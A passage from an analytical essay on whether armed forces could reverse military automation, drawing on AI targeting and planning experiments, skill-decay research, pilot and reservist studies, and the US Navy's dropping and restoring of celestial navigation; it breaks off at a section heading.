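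The figure of 20 staff in place of more than 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which is based on interviews and a visit to one of the 18th Airborne Corps's development exercises. The corps achieved this saving in exercises rather than in combat, during its Scarlet Dragon series, which progresses from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Probasco withheld operational details of a system still in use. Tech Brew nevertheless applied the figure to Iran, writing that AI "apparently" cut the work there to about 20 people.

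Even if Maven saved much less labor, the manual method would still be short of staff. Suppose that preparing a target without Maven takes one person ten hours. Twenty people working twelve-hour shifts could then prepare 24 targets a day, or 48 if training doubled their speed. Matching the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would take around 285 people at the original speed. An army could eventually find that many people, but not immediately after the software failed.

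More people would not help against incoming missiles, where the problem is reaction time. This difference between attack and defense matters for withdrawing automation, because an attacking commander can choose to hit fewer targets, while a defending commander must work at the enemy's pace. The Iran figures therefore don't show that American forces had to strike as fast as they did. A fast campaign can also hit the wrong targets. According to Breaking Defense, strikes on the first day killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Critics cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

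Enemy automation is another reason to think that skill is not the main obstacle. Reid lists "increasingly capable enemy artificial intelligence" among the things that leave soldiers less time to decide. Researchers at CSET examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024 to learn how it hopes to use AI in command, intelligence and targeting. Such requests show what a military wants to buy, not what it has, but they are enough to feed the distrust between opponents that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Training soldiers would not ease that distrust, though an agreement that both sides could verify might.

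### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared military staff with tools from private companies in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Both work on the same problems and produce courses of action, which are outline plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets with the aircraft available. All the figures come from the Air Force, which ran the experiments and wants the tools.

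In the second round, in 2025, people using traditional methods wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave these numbers to reporters, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed. The general added that some of the AI plans were not completely viable, with subtle errors such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as on par with people in accuracy. Both statements can be true if the human plans were often flawed too.

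Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third round, held in autumn, people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained much of that gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, given them about 20 pages to read and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could process it. The headline comparison also compares the best of several tools with typical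 human results.

The 48% therefore came from planners who were not fully skilled, and the experiment cannot show that fully skilled planners would produce worse plans than the machine. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the difference in speed, because practice is unlikely to cut 19 minutes to one. Even so, the faster speed may save only a modest share of the time a whole operation takes. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. If every step took people 19 minutes, all 13 would take just over four hours, and automating one would save about 7% of that time. The saving would grow as companies automated the other steps, though Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was yet ready for operational use.

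The subtle errors in the second round also show that skill still matters despite the speed. Somebody has to notice that the sensor is wrong for the weather, and Major General Claude expects people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. If an officer needs 15 minutes to check ten plans properly, the staff gets more options but decides hardly any faster. An officer who has never written such a plan may need longer or may miss the error.

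Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round that tested a government-owned interface that can run competing companies' tools. This would make it easier to replace one company's tool with another's, but not to reverse the automation.

### Skills a force can afford to lose

Some lost skills do not need to be rebuilt. Appiah regards most deskilling as benign in the long run, because skills often become obsolete along with the equipment that required them. He distinguishes this from erosive deskilling, in which overreliance on tools wears down basic abilities "with no compensating gain". Erosive deskilling can deplete a system's reserve skills, which people seldom need but must have when things go wrong. He worries most about what he calls constitutive deskilling, the erosion of judgement, imagination and empathy. The loss of moral skill, as Vallor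 describes it, belongs in this last category.

Telegraphy, his example of a benign loss, also applies to the military. Nineteenth-century armies employed operators fluent in Morse code to send and read messages over telegraph wires. Armies then abandoned the wires, and no commander now wants the operators back. An enemy could not create a need for them, because the network they worked on is gone. Losing the skill of sending Morse by radio is less clearly benign, since a simple transmitter still works when more complicated equipment fails.

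On this view, losing a skill is harmless if no plausible failure would make the force need it and no other necessary ability depends on it. Landline telegraphy meets both conditions. Labelling radar tracks by hand may meet neither, because the software can break down and a crew that has never labelled a track would have trouble checking the software's labels.

Whether losing a skill matters can also change over time. Appiah lists the end of sextant skills among past losses that came with better overall performance, and later in the same essay approves of the Naval Academy's decision to teach celestial navigation again. The prospect of GPS jamming had made the skill valuable again. It is easier to call a loss harmless in hindsight than in advance, when a planner deciding which course to close must guess what an enemy will be able to jam in twenty years.

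Appiah's medical evidence supports his argument better for hospitals than for armies. In one study he cites, doctors used AI for three months to spot polyps during colonoscopies, and their detection rate without it then fell by six percentage points. Another study, pooling data from 24,000 patients, found that AI assistance raised overall detection by roughly 20%. Appiah concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the help, which seems right for hospitals. Unlike a hospital, however, an army has opponents who want to jam its software and force its soldiers to work without it.

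Another experiment he describes could help show where to draw Reid's line. People were better than software at telling apart similar species of bird, and the two working together did better than either alone. Software was better at identifying fake hotel reviews, and people who worked with it second-guessed it too often and made the results worse. A commander could run the same comparison on military tasks, keep up practice where people improve the results, and stop funding it where they make the results worse and a machine failure would do little harm.

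### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to a few points that military experience can test, from sextants and jammed GPS to the removal of Claude.

- How fast does skill fade, and how fast does it return? If operators keep most of a skill for years or recover it within days, four drills a year may be plenty. The lock-in argument needs skill to fade quickly and return slowly, at least for the abilities that matter most.
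- Do institutions restore skill in practice? Reid describes what commanders ought to do. Hagerott and Kulveit and his colleagues describe incentives that push the other way, and a proposal is not evidence that an army will fund it.
- Does restoration displace the machine or only back it up? Appiah's few sailors with sextants are there for the day the satellites fail, and Reid wants AI in daily use. Both would count backup restoration as success. Someone who hopes for rollback would not.
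- Can any of this happen during combat? A commander who withdraws a system in the middle of a campaign has only the skills the unit brought with it, because the people who would need retraining are busy fighting.

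## How fast unused skill fades and how fast it returns

A commander who switches off an automated system needs to know how well the crew will perform the manual method on its first attempt after a break, which psychologists call retention. A training command planning to bring the method back also needs to know how many weeks of teaching it would take. Psychologists measure the ease of return as relearning savings, the share of the original training time that a person no longer needs. If a technician took 40 hours to learn manual plotting and 10 hours to regain it five years later, the savings are 1 − 10/40, or 75%, however badly the first attempt went. Someone who never learned manual plotting has no savings.

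MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a research review, describes skill retention as an especially common problem in automated systems and in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks that may never arise for real in anyone's career.

### What the pooled experiments show

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results from experiments in which people learned a task, stopped practicing it, and took a test later. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reproduces their figures and applies their method to studies from the same period, keeping only tasks with a substantial physical component.

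Both analyses express the loss in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A loss of 1.0 means that, after the break, the average person scores lower than 84% of the group did when training ended. The number of results behind each estimate is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, physical tasks scored for accuracy |
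|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91, including breaks under a day) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column traces how one person forgets one task. In Arthur's figures, people appear to do better after two months than after two days because the studies with two-month breaks tested different tasks. Some of the short-interval studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, and Tatel suspects that this explains much of the gap between the columns in the first week. Both columns still show a large loss after six months. Arthur's average for breaks of more than a year is based on only three results.

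Tatel then gathered 1,352 results from 457 sources, many of them recent medical studies with longer breaks, and fitted a straight line through them. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. On that line, the average person loses one standard deviation of accuracy in nine to twelve months and about two in two years. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of the analysis, reports that people lose half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about thirteen.

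Skill loss varies a lot between tasks around these averages, and it may not follow a straight line. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 effects from workplace-relevant studies, reports a smaller overall loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break. Extended to ten years, Tatel's line predicts a loss of nearly ten standard deviations, which is meaningless because forgetting can't leave someone far less skilled than a person who was never trained. Tatel fitted the line to breaks of up to 24 months and left out two studies with breaks of five and ten years because they would have skewed the estimate.

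Test averages can make the losses look smaller than they are. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people did better after the break than before it. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, so the later test may have served as more practice, but 122 were longer. Tatel thinks this is partly because people relearn during a test with many attempts, and researchers often report only the average. He compares it to an adult getting back on a bicycle, who wobbles at first and rides smoothly soon after. A shaky start may do harm in resuscitation, where the early chest compressions can decide whether the patient lives. The first minutes also matter for an air-defence crew whose software has just failed, and the published averages probably overstate how well people perform that early.

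Early twentieth-century experiments cited by Tatel found that people who had lost a motor skill relearned it in far fewer trials than they had first needed. For a training command, this means that a person who scores like a beginner on the first day can still need much less training than a beginner.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are the most studied group whose manual work machines have taken over. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules still reflect this difference, since a pilot can fly alone in good visibility after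 almost two years without flying, but can fly on instruments only after a gap of six months or less.

Autopilots create a different sort of break from practice, because the pilot is still in the cockpit every week. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, removing the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows which way to steer) switched off, and none practised navigating by the older radio beacons.

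The pilots' manual control remained good. On arrival, flying without either aid, they went off course in one of 48 cases. Their navigation was much worse. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so nearly all still knew how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, and three descended below the published minimum height. One pilot completed the whole exercise without such an error.

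The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and introduced faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Pilots who said they practised puzzling indications in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may be drilling only a few familiar failures, which is the limitation Bainbridge saw in simulators.

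These results don't measure a rate of decay, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group that still navigated by beacon every week. With only 16 volunteers, some sizeable differences were not statistically significant. For example, pilots missed their assigned speed on arrival in 8% of cases on autopilot and in 15% to 23% by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, but this may be because weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

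Other researchers are less reassuring about hand-flying skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, found that practice and training made a significant difference among 57 Airbus pilots. In the largest of these experiments, *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a precision approach by hand from raw instrument readings. They conclude that automation erodes fine motor skill, and that long-haul crews in particular need extra manual training or a spell of short-haul flying because they make only a few flights a month.

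The studies disagree partly because they set different standards for error. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot can be noticeably rusty and still stay within those limits. The right standard for a military task depends on how much error the task allows, which may be less for a gunner than for a helmsman in open water.

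All these pilots had once mastered flying by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines teach hand flying less thoroughly in future.

### Reservists called back to the Army

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army recalled soldiers from its Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people who have left their units but still owe the Army service. Most do no training while in it. Robert Wisher and colleagues at the US Army Research Institute analysed records on more than 17,000 who reported. Job knowledge, measured by written tests, had faded mostly within six months, while weapons skill held up until about the tenth month. Soldiers in armour and combat engineering had lost more than those in infantry, maintenance and supply. Soldiers' scores on the Army's skill test before leaving best predicted how much they had kept.

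Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, followed one company of 241 infantrymen through ten days of refresher training at Fort Benning, Georgia. They shot well, averaging 26.4 hits out of 39 on a short-range machine-gun exercise, compared with 21.6 for recent recruits in initial training, and 88% set their rifle sights within the standard number of rounds. Barely half passed every part of the fitness test, but it began at five in the morning, most said they had slept four hours, and several admitted aiming for the minimum score.

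This is good evidence that a force can quickly reuse people who left recently. The Army had recalled only soldiers who had entered the reserve in the previous twelve months, and the typical infantryman had been out for about six months. The company was also unusually experienced. In the records Evans sampled, a third of its men held the badge for infantry combat, compared with 9% in the other companies. The course lasted ten days, but that doesn't show how long anyone needed, and the soldiers shot those machine-gun scores on the fifth day.

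An exercise at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri two years later was a better test of longer absences. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) reports on 76 volunteers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years before. They trained for five days, three of them on engineering tasks such as laying mines and priming explosives. Before each lesson, the instructors invited anyone who thought they could already do the task to try it. Very few came forward, and most of those failed.

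On a written test before the course, 38% of the engineers scored at least 70%, which the researchers counted as proficient. Five days later, 63% did. On the practical tests, they completed more than four-fifths of the tasks without mistakes or prompting. Their scores on topics the course left out barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.6%. Relearning to prime explosives apparently didn't help with the rest of the job, so a force should expect to reteach every task it wants to restore.

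Engineers who had been away for more than four years did about as well, both before and after the course, as those who had been away for less than two. This seems to contradict a steady monthly loss, most likely because forgetting is steep at first and then levels off. Even the most recent leavers had been out for seven months, by which time, according to the 1991 evidence, most of the loss in job knowledge had already happened. If so, this helps the case for reversal, because a force that has waited two years would lose little more by waiting five. But only about 17 of the engineers had been away for more than eight years, and people who doubt they can still do a job may not volunteer to return to it for two weeks.

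The engineers' experience before leaving mattered much more than how long ago they left. Half had served at least one full tour, while the rest had been on active duty only for their initial course. Among the 70 soldiers with aptitude scores, the researchers counted 61% of the full-tour group as proficient before the refresher and 75% after it, compared with 15% and 53% of those with only the initial course. Part of the gap reflects aptitude, since more of the second group had low scores on the Army's entrance test. But even among high scorers, 78% of the full-tour group were proficient before the refresher, compared with 25% of the other group. Psychologists attribute this kind of difference to overlearning, or continuing to practise after the first success.

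This matters for restoring a manual backup because a newcomer who takes a short manual course and then spends years with the machine resembles the engineers who had only taken the initial course, not those who had done the work for years. The training record would show both the newcomer and an experienced manual operator as qualified.

Neither Army study measured relearning savings directly, because no group of complete beginners took the same refresher. The Army's planning figures give a rough estimate. They allowed about two weeks for a rapid refresher, about four for a longer one, and up to several months for retraining a soldier in a new trade. If "several months" means twelve weeks, a refresher saves 67% to 83% of the training time. This estimate is generous, since the rapid course covers only selected tasks, and the Army assigned soldiers to courses by time away, which Wisher and colleagues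 found to be a poor guide. They also cautioned that a soldier who succeeds minutes after a demonstration may only be imitating the instructor, and that those who needed the most coaching might fail again later. They limited their findings to step-by-step procedures.

The fast return also depended on a school that was already running. Fort Leonard Wood had a refresher course on file, reserve instructors assigned to teach it, specialists who regularly taught some of the tasks, and about one instructor for every six students. The Army had never stopped laying mines by hand, so the reservists were returning to work that other soldiers still did. Reservists in a force that had automated the task everywhere would not have that advantage.

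### Forgetting and never learning

Newer studies of AI assistance cover both experienced professionals and beginners. The best-known study of experienced professionals is the Polish colonoscopy study behind the six-point fall that Appiah cites. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

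Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients' health or the season. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way. If the effect is real, it is probably not forgetting through disuse, because the doctors were still doing hundreds of unaided procedures. They may have searched the image less carefully once they were used to software that searched it for them. This habit might reverse quickly without the software, but the comparison ended after three months, so it cannot show whether the rate recovered.

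For beginners, the question is whether they learn the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest in finding errors in code. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

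Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. In three of them, people asked for explanations or thought the problem through themselves, and the average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern covers just a handful, and because they chose their own approach, the more capable may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The experiment was also short, with the quiz straight after at most 35 minutes of work. It shows that people can finish a task without learning it, but not how they would have done after a year on the job.

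Other recent work points in the same direction, with exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once AI was removed, and people asked more often when asking cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests, which ban AI. The paper's explanation is that these contests select people who had used AI to practise more rather than less. An unaided test before promotion might likewise identify staff officers who had learned, but it would not teach the rest.

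The exception closest to the Polish study also comes from endoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards than doctors who trained conventionally. Using a tool that points out every polyp may be a good way to learn what polyps look like. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

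*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why larger-scale data are hard to get. Organisations record an enormous amount of what people produce with AI, but almost never what the same people could do without it. The paper therefore stops short of claiming that AI is eroding learning at scale. Armed forces lack the same data. There seems to be no published experiment that tests a military staff unaided, gives it generative AI for some months and tests it unaided again. The Air Force's DASH trials measured speed and accuracy, but not how planners' skill changed over time.

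The difference between the two groups matters more for reversal than any of these effects. The Polish doctors had spent years looking for polyps without help, so if the software broke they would be somewhat worse at a job they knew, while a programmer who let the assistant write everything has no earlier competence to return to.

### After two, ten and twenty years

Suppose the air-defence force stops labelling tracks by hand today.

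After two years, most of the operators will still be people who once knew the method. The evidence is strongest for this interval, though it comes from other tasks. On Tatel's line, the average operator would be about two standard deviations less accurate than at the end of training, when roughly 98% of operators would have done better than that. People who had done the work for years should be more accurate, particularly at tasks done with the hands. If a commander withdrew the software without warning, the crew would be slow and error-prone. If the crew could be spared for a week or two with instructors, most of them could probably recover the routine steps. They are much less certain to recover the judgement needed to handle an ambiguous track. The pilots' experience is discouraging, and nobody has measured how quickly that ability comes back.

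The 1991 reservists' written job knowledge faded within six months, and the 1971 pilots' instrument skills slipped within four months. Drilling a procedure once a quarter therefore looks sensible for people who once mastered it, and once a year looks too seldom. This is an inference from related tasks.

Estimates for a ten-year gap are mostly extrapolation. Data on the 1993 engineers suggest that the few who had been away that long could still relearn simple procedures in days. But in the earlier turnover example, about four-fifths of the original crew have left after ten years, and their replacements need the full course. A force that planned its return from the studies of forgetting would allow weeks for retraining, when most of its people would need months.

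None of these studies covers a gap of twenty years, and better research on forgetting would hardly help, because after that long almost everyone in the branch would be a newcomer. Restoring the skill would take as long as teaching a beginner, plus the time to find or train instructors. For procedures, the Army's schools suggest that this means months rather than decades. But the engineers who were readiest to return had also spent two years or more on the job after their course, and a force with no manual work left would first have to create such jobs.

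## How the US Navy dropped and restored celestial navigation

In 2006 the US Navy stopped training its fleet in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. It began teaching some officers again in 2011 and others from 2015. The gap was longer than most studies of forgetting cover, so the Navy had to rebuild the teaching as well as refresh people's memories.

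### From a sextant angle to a position

A sextant is a hand-held instrument that measures angles with mirrors and a sliding arm. The navigator uses it to bring the image of a star down to the horizon, then reads off the star's altitude, which is its angle above the horizon. At that moment the star is directly above one point on the Earth's surface, where its altitude is 90 degrees. Its altitude falls by one degree for every 60 nautical miles between the observer and that point. If the navigator measures 50 degrees, the star is 40 degrees from overhead, so the ship is 2,400 nautical miles from the point.

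One measurement therefore puts the ship somewhere on a circle with a radius of 2,400 miles. A second star gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points. The two points are usually so far apart that the navigator knows which is right.

The point beneath the star moves west by 15 degrees of longitude an hour as the Earth turns. To locate it, the navigator needs the exact time at Greenwich and an almanac, a book of tables showing where each celestial body is throughout the year. A clock that is four seconds wrong shifts the result by up to a nautical mile.

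Circles that size do not fit on a useful chart, so navigators start from an estimated position and calculate the altitude, *H*, that the star would have there:

sin *H* = sin *L* × sin *d* + cos *L* × cos *d* × cos *t*

Here *L* is the estimated latitude, *d* is the latitude of the point beneath the star, and *t* is the difference in longitude between that point and the ship. Suppose the formula gives 41 degrees 20 minutes and the sextant gives 41 degrees 32 minutes. The star is 12 minutes of arc higher than it would be at the estimated position, so the ship is 12 nautical miles closer than that position to the point beneath the star. The navigator measures 12 miles from the estimated position toward the star and draws a line there at right angles to that direction. The ship is somewhere on this line, which approximates a short piece of the very large circle around the point beneath the star.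 Lines from two or more stars cross at the ship's position, which navigators call a fix.

The navigator also has to correct each reading for the sextant's error, the height of the observer's eye above the water and the bending of light in the atmosphere. The ship also moves between readings. Kaplan warns in *Determining the Position and Motion of a Vessel from Celestial Observations*, a US Naval Observatory paper from the mid-1990s, that uncertain currents can cause trouble once the readings span more than about half an hour.

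Celestial navigation uses all three kinds of ability. Bringing a star to the horizon from a rolling deck is a hand skill, calculating the position is a procedure, and deciding how far to trust a fix taken through broken cloud is judgement. A skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles, an Academy instructor said in Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), while GPS is accurate to within feet. An error of a mile or two rarely matters in mid-ocean but can wreck a ship near a reef. Star fixes are also normally possible only around dawn and dusk, when the navigator can see both the stars and the horizon.

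### How the teaching ended

Kaplan wrote that ships of the US Navy still practised celestial navigation every day, because policy required two independent ways of finding position. But in Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*, Master Chief James Fox recalls that the Navy had already removed the skill from ship inspections and from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted navigation specialists, in the mid-1990s. If he is right, this testing ended about a decade before the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation.

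Accounts disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Associated Press report says that midshipmen studied the subject until 1998, when the Academy cut a required course and added lessons on computer navigation. Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*, written at the time, calls the newspaper reports misleading and says the Academy would keep teaching the sextant but replace pencil-and-paper calculation with commercial software. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Academy's announcement of the subject's return, dates its removal to 2006. These accounts are consistent if the full course ended in 1998 and the remaining lessons ended in 2006. The Associated Press report also says that some lessons continued for a few years.

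Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed Navy training, said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* that the Navy dropped celestial navigation because there was not enough training time for everything. Young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, the Navy's electronic chart display. This was the step in the lock-in argument where learning a new machine takes up the hours once spent on the old skill.

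The Coast Guard Academy followed a similar path. It once taught coastal and celestial navigation in semester-long courses, then compressed them into one course, and taught no celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Group | Teaching ended | Teaching returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers training as ship navigators | 2006 | 2011 | 5 years |
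| Naval Academy midshipmen | 2006, after the full course ended in 1998 | 2015 | 9 years |
| Officers trained at civilian universities (Naval ROTC) | 2000 | 2015, in pilot courses | 15 years |
| Enlisted quartermasters | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | About 10 years |
| Coast Guard Academy cadets | 2005 | 2008 | 3 years |

The 15-year gap that some accounts attribute to the Naval Academy was therefore in Naval ROTC. The Academy taught no celestial navigation for nine years and offered no full course for 17.

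### Three hours at Annapolis, 26 at Newport

The Academy brought the subject back on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, but the reasons are less clear. The Associated Press credits the threat of cyberattacks, but in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* a Navy spokeswoman denies that this fear influenced the decision. The instructor quoted in the same article cites cyberattacks as one reason students need the class. Arneson considers equipment and electrical faults more likely causes of failure. White mentioned a wish to return to fundamentals, and added that electronic navigation had become easier to use and so took less time to teach. Improvements in the automated system therefore freed some teaching time, an effect missing from the lock-in argument.

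Third-year students at the Naval Academy got only three hours of celestial navigation theory, taught with slides, homework and a standard textbook, within a larger navigation course. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they did not learn to use the sextant. One midshipman who held a sextant in class told HeraldNet that a person could spend a year just learning to use it. The Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, gave ship navigators 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, covering the full process from timing a sight to plotting the fix.

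The difference makes sense if the Navy wanted one competent navigator per ship and general awareness among everyone else, which is close to what Appiah recommends for reserve skills. It also means that the Academy's return to teaching celestial navigation is weak evidence that its graduates can navigate by the stars.

### Who could still teach it

Some of the Navy's instructors had little experience with celestial navigation. The officer who taught the revived Academy class told HeraldNet that flooding in the generators had cut all power to his ship on a recent tour. He found it "a little bit scary" because he was not very comfortable with celestial navigation. A colleague, Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 and then never needed a sextant aboard his cruiser.

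The Naval Academy got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for civilian ships and had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. Captain Timothy Tisch, an instructor there, shared his materials. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, despite requests from people who wanted to display them in museums or on mantelpieces.

In 2016 Kings Point also sent four midshipmen to the destroyer USS *Benfold*. The ship's captain, Commander Justin Harts, describes their work in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*. He admits that he was "pretty rusty" at celestial navigation and not up to teaching it. He challenged the midshipmen and the ship's quartermasters to navigate from Japan to Guam without GPS or inertial systems. On the first night they fixed the ship's position to within five nautical miles of the GPS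 reading. Over 1,341 miles the ship was never more than four miles off its planned track, which was close enough to sight Guam.

Other ships had their own experts. On the *Bonhomme Richard*, Fox was the only quartermaster who had learned celestial navigation in a classroom, in 1991, and he taught the others on the job while the Navy offered no course. The Army also had instructors, since *It's in the stars for marine operations instructors, students* (Bridgwater, 2011) describes Army mariners learning the subject that year.

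This is what the turnover example would predict. At 15% turnover a year, about 23% of those serving in 2006 would still have been there in 2015. The Navy restored celestial navigation while it still had people like Fox. After another 15 years, it would probably have had almost none left and depended entirely on outsiders.

One attempt to preserve the skill through individuals failed. Retired Navy captain Terry Carraway founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country needed them in an emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway told the Associated Press. A group of experts shrinks every year unless it trains successors, as Kings Point did with each year's new students.

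Kings Point also had a reason to continue that did not depend on the Navy, since merchant officers must pass a sextant assessment to work beyond coastal waters. The Massachusetts Maritime Academy's version requires candidates to measure the sun's altitude to within half a minute of arc of the assessor's answer and record the time to within two seconds. Each limit corresponds to a position error of roughly half a nautical mile at most. Civilian licensing rules preserved both the teachers and the standard while the Navy had no celestial training.

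### Software and a missing clock

The revived skill is still partly automated, because Navy and Coast Guard navigators can use STELLA, a Naval Observatory program, to do the calculation. In Taggart (*Defense Matters*), a Coast Guard Academy graduate describes how it worked aboard the Academy's sailing ship *Eagle* in 2016. The user enters an estimated position, the ship's course and speed, the height of the eye above the water, the sextant error, and the angle and exact time of each sighting. STELLA then plots the lines and gives a latitude and longitude with a margin of error. *Sight Reductions*, a chapter of the official US navigation manual, gives the precision of the program's calculations as about 30 metres, so nearly all the error comes from the person holding the sextant. The U.S. Coast Guard Academy's *Getting Hands-On* describes cadets in the class of 2026 learning celestial navigation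 with STELLA, while a former instructor did the same work by hand for comparison.

This arrangement spares sailors the procedure they are most likely to forget and leaves them the manual skill, which the pilot studies suggest may last longer. It makes sense for a ship that has lost GPS but still has power, but if the laptops run out of charge, the ship needs someone who can do the calculation on paper.

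Doug Taggart found a more serious weakness on the *Eagle*. The ship had no chronometer, the precise clock navigators traditionally used for star sights, and the cadets were reading the time from the electronic chart display, which got it from GPS. When he pointed this out, they replied, "But we don't look at the latitude and longitude." If an enemy had shifted the GPS time by a minute, the cadets' calculated position could have been off by 15 miles, and they would have seen no obvious sign of the error in their sextant work.

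Replacing the clock is easy, because an ordinary quartz watch is accurate enough if someone sets it before GPS fails and keeps track of its error. *Benfold*'s navigators used a watch and a pocket calculator. Noticing the dependence is harder. RNTF's *The Art and Science of Navigation* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, retells the *Eagle* story and gives another example. Sailors once set the ship's latitude on the gyrocompass by hand, but modern gyrocompasses typically take it from GPS. A navy could thus fully restore a skill and still find that the equipment used with it depends on the system the skill is supposed to replace.

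### What crews have done at sea

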